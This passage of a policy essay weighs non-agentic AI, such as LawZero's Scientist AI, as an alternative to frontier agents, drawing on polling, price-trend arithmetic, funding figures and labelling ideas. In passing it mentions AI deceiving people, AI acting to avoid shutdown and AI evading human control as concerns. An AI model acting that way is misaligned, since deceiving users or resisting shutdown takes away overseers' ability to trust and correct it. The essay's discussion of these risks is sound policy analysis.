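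The same thing happened with data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. When the alternative to a ban was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters wanted the ban. When the alternative came with safety rules and protection for workers, 38% did, although the wording of the ban was the same.

Campaigners who want a ban therefore have good reason to fear a respectable compromise. But the institute offered voters rules for AI rather than a different kind of AI, and people often choose a moderate option over an extreme one whatever the subject. The participants also came from online panels that people choose to join, which may not represent all voters.

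Strict standards might also achieve much of what a ban would. The standards in the poll included measures to stop AI from evading human control. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. If no company can show this, enforcing the standards would halt development. Many voters may dislike the word "ban" more than what a ban would do. The danger for campaigners is that legislators adopt much weaker standards, which companies could easily meet and then advertise.

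### Competing with a product that keeps improving

New gas power in the United States cost $83 per megawatt-hour in 2009 and $78 in 2025, so solar power could catch up simply by becoming cheaper itself. A substitute for frontier AI has to catch up with a product whose price is also falling. If *s* is the share by which the substitute's price falls each year and *f* the share by which the original's price falls, then after *n* years

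price ratio = starting ratio × ((1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*))ⁿ.

Suppose the substitute starts at four times the original's price, roughly where solar power stood in 2009, and becomes 20% cheaper each year.

| Yearly fall in the original's price | Price ratio after five years | Years until the prices match |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | 6 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 12 |
| 20% | 4.0 | Never |
| 30% | 7.8 | Never |

Prices for AI of a given quality have fallen far faster than 30% a year. Stanford University's AI Index found that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of text) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, equivalent to halving every three months. Customers who always want the newest model have saved much less, because companies charge more for their best products.

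The length of the tasks AI can complete on its own has also grown quickly. Measurements cited by the AI Policy Institute show it doubling about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. At the seven-month rate, a non-agentic system that matched today's best models but arrived two years from now would compete with agents that can handle tasks 11 times as long as today's. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), the page for a podcast interview, critics of Scientist AI similarly argue that frontier AI is advancing so fast, and costs so much to match, that Bengio's alternative may come too late to matter.

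This comparison is too pessimistic for some uses. Makers of safer AI can buy the same cheaper chips and borrow many of the same methods. Many people's needs stay fairly constant. Someone who wants help understanding a medical letter needs a tool that explains it well, and gains little from one that can also run a company. For people like this, a substitute can become good enough even as it falls further behind the frontier. Employers competing with rivals who use the latest agents would be much harder to satisfy.

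### Who pays for non-agentic AI?

Charities funded LawZero at first. It began in June 2025 with $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, according to Fortune (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months. The Gates Foundation added a grant that August (Hemmadi 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero much more, up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million).

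That is only slightly more than Anthropic earned on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. The company has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, nearly 4,000 times as much. Bengio writes that he has a plan to secure "billions more", but even $8 billion would be 1% of those commitments.

Other organisations besides LawZero are developing alternatives, though. Google's parent company has spent heavily on narrow AI, including AlphaFold and Waymo's driverless cars, because it expects to profit from it. Funding is scarcest for AI that is both general and non-agentic. Bengio said in Davos that companies prefer agents because agents are "where they can make the fast buck" (Fortune, 2026).

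### What could close the gap?

Public money helped make solar power cheap, but it would have to do more for AI, because LawZero needs money to catch up and then more each year to keep pace. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that some of the new funding will pay for computing infrastructure in Canada, which LawZero says it needs for large-scale research. *Keep the Future Human* suggests going further, with AI developed by governments or by non-profits modelled on Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser.

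Governments could also help makers of controllable AI tools by buying from them. If hospitals, schools and tax offices bought only AI whose developers could guarantee its limits, these makers would have a steady income before they could compete for private customers. Armed forces would probably be the last to adopt such a policy.

Legal liability would make agents more expensive without making tools cheaper. Suppose an agent costs a company £10,000 a year and a tool with a human supervisor costs £16,000. The agent has a 1% annual chance of causing £1 million of damage, and the supervised tool has a 0.1% chance. If the company were liable for that damage, its expected annual cost would be £20,000 with the agent and £17,000 with the supervised tool.

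| | Agent | Supervised tool |
|---|---|---|
| Price | £10,000 | £16,000 |
| Expected damage | £10,000 | £1,000 |
| Total, if the company pays for damage | £20,000 | £17,000 |

The company will buy the agent unless it has to pay for the damage itself, in which case it will choose the tool. Liability works well for accidents of this size, but it gives companies too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because none of them could pay for one.

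Limits on frontier training are the most direct answer, since they would stop or slow development of the product that the substitute has to match. *Keep the Future Human* predicts that companies would then put their resources into making smaller systems better, more varied and more specialised. This is plausible, and resembles how chemical companies developed new refrigerants once they expected limits on CFCs. But the improved systems would come only after the limits, so campaigners could not rely on them to win those limits.

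### A respectable alternative

A safer kind of AI would let people criticise frontier companies without seeming to oppose progress. Someone with a sick relative could support AI that predicts protein structures and still think it wrong to build superintelligence. Campaigners could also use AI in their work with less risk of looking hypocritical, a problem that troubled climate activists.

A safer kind of AI might also make it easier for researchers to quit frontier labs. In an interview that Bengio's letter quotes, Coxon describes an "atmosphere of almost resignation" at Anthropic, where people accepted that the race would happen anyway and tried to make their own part in it as safe as possible. A credible alternative would give them a reason to doubt that the race is inevitable. Bengio presents LawZero as one, and tells researchers that it lacks time and people like them.

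So far this effect is probably small. LawZero had only about 40 staff in July 2026, so it could not have employed many of the people Bengio was addressing. Researchers can also leave a frontier company without building a substitute for its products. When Benton left Anthropic, he planned to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems.

### Safety as a selling point

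The idea of a safer kind of AI can also protect the industry if a frontier company persuades people that its own product is the safe choice. The MisAnthropic signatories accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. Miller likewise dismisses safety work at frontier companies as public relations. But others who want to stigmatise frontier AI would spare people not directly responsible for building it.

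A company can be more careful than its competitors and still build the frontier AI that campaigners want to stop. Customers who switch to it may reduce some risks, but they are still using frontier AI. They may also feel they have done their part and lose interest in stricter laws.

However, voters do not seem easy to reassure in this way. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, they preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and compulsory reviews of the most capable models to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%. A company's promises would probably reduce opposition less than a law that appeared to solve the problem.

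Narrow AI can also help frontier companies avoid regulation. Opponents of regulation already point to faster drug discovery, and science is the use of AI that Americans are most likely to welcome. A new medicine developed with a narrow system strengthens the case for leaving frontier companies alone if people credit "AI" as a whole, but weakens it if they credit the narrow system and see that they can have the medicine without superintelligence. Google develops both AlphaFold and frontier models, much as tobacco companies profit from both cigarettes and vapes, so it has little reason to encourage the distinction.

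LawZero could also unintentionally help frontier companies by giving them a guardrail for their agents. The companies could then sell those agents as independently supervised. If the guardrail worked, the agents would be safer and milder criticism would be fair. If it caught only ordinary mistakes and missed the failures that worry Bengio most, the companies would gain a better reputation without deserving it.

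### Can people tell the two kinds apart?

A wind turbine looks different from a coal plant, but a chatbot, an agent and a Scientist AI could all look like the same text box on a screen. Even Miller, who wants to stigmatise only one part of the industry, wishes there were better terms to distinguish it from the rest.

Most Americans know something about AI but not enough to make this distinction reliably. When Bryson Gillette asked people about 16 things AI might be able to do, only 24% gave at least 12 correct answers, and 61% gave between eight and 11. People knew that AI can recommend films and translate text, but just under half correctly judged whether it can deceive people. Fewer knew whether it can act to avoid being shut down, even though shutdown resistance is one of the main reasons for wanting a non-agentic alternative.

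Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used a major AI tool, but that they are much less comfortable with AI that makes decisions about them. This distinction is close to the one campaigners draw between tools and agents, but not the same. People may be uneasy about a narrow program that scores loan applications, because it makes decisions about them, but see no harm in a frontier agent that writes code for them.

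Many of the public's other worries also apply to the AI that campaigners want to keep. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, which are narrow AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI threatening human survival, but that they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Criminals can use a controllable tool to do harm too. Neighbours who object to a data centre cannot tell whether its computers are forecasting the weather or training a frontier model.

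Buyers can choose a safer product that looks the same as the harmful one if they are told which is which. Spray cans with and without CFCs looked much alike, and household electricity is the same whether it comes from wind or coal, but companies told customers what they were buying. AI tools could carry a similar label if independent evaluators checked how much computing power went into training them, what they can do without approval and whether a person can always shut them down. The label would be harder to maintain than one on a spray can, because a company can give an AI service new abilities overnight, and evaluators would have to test it again each time.
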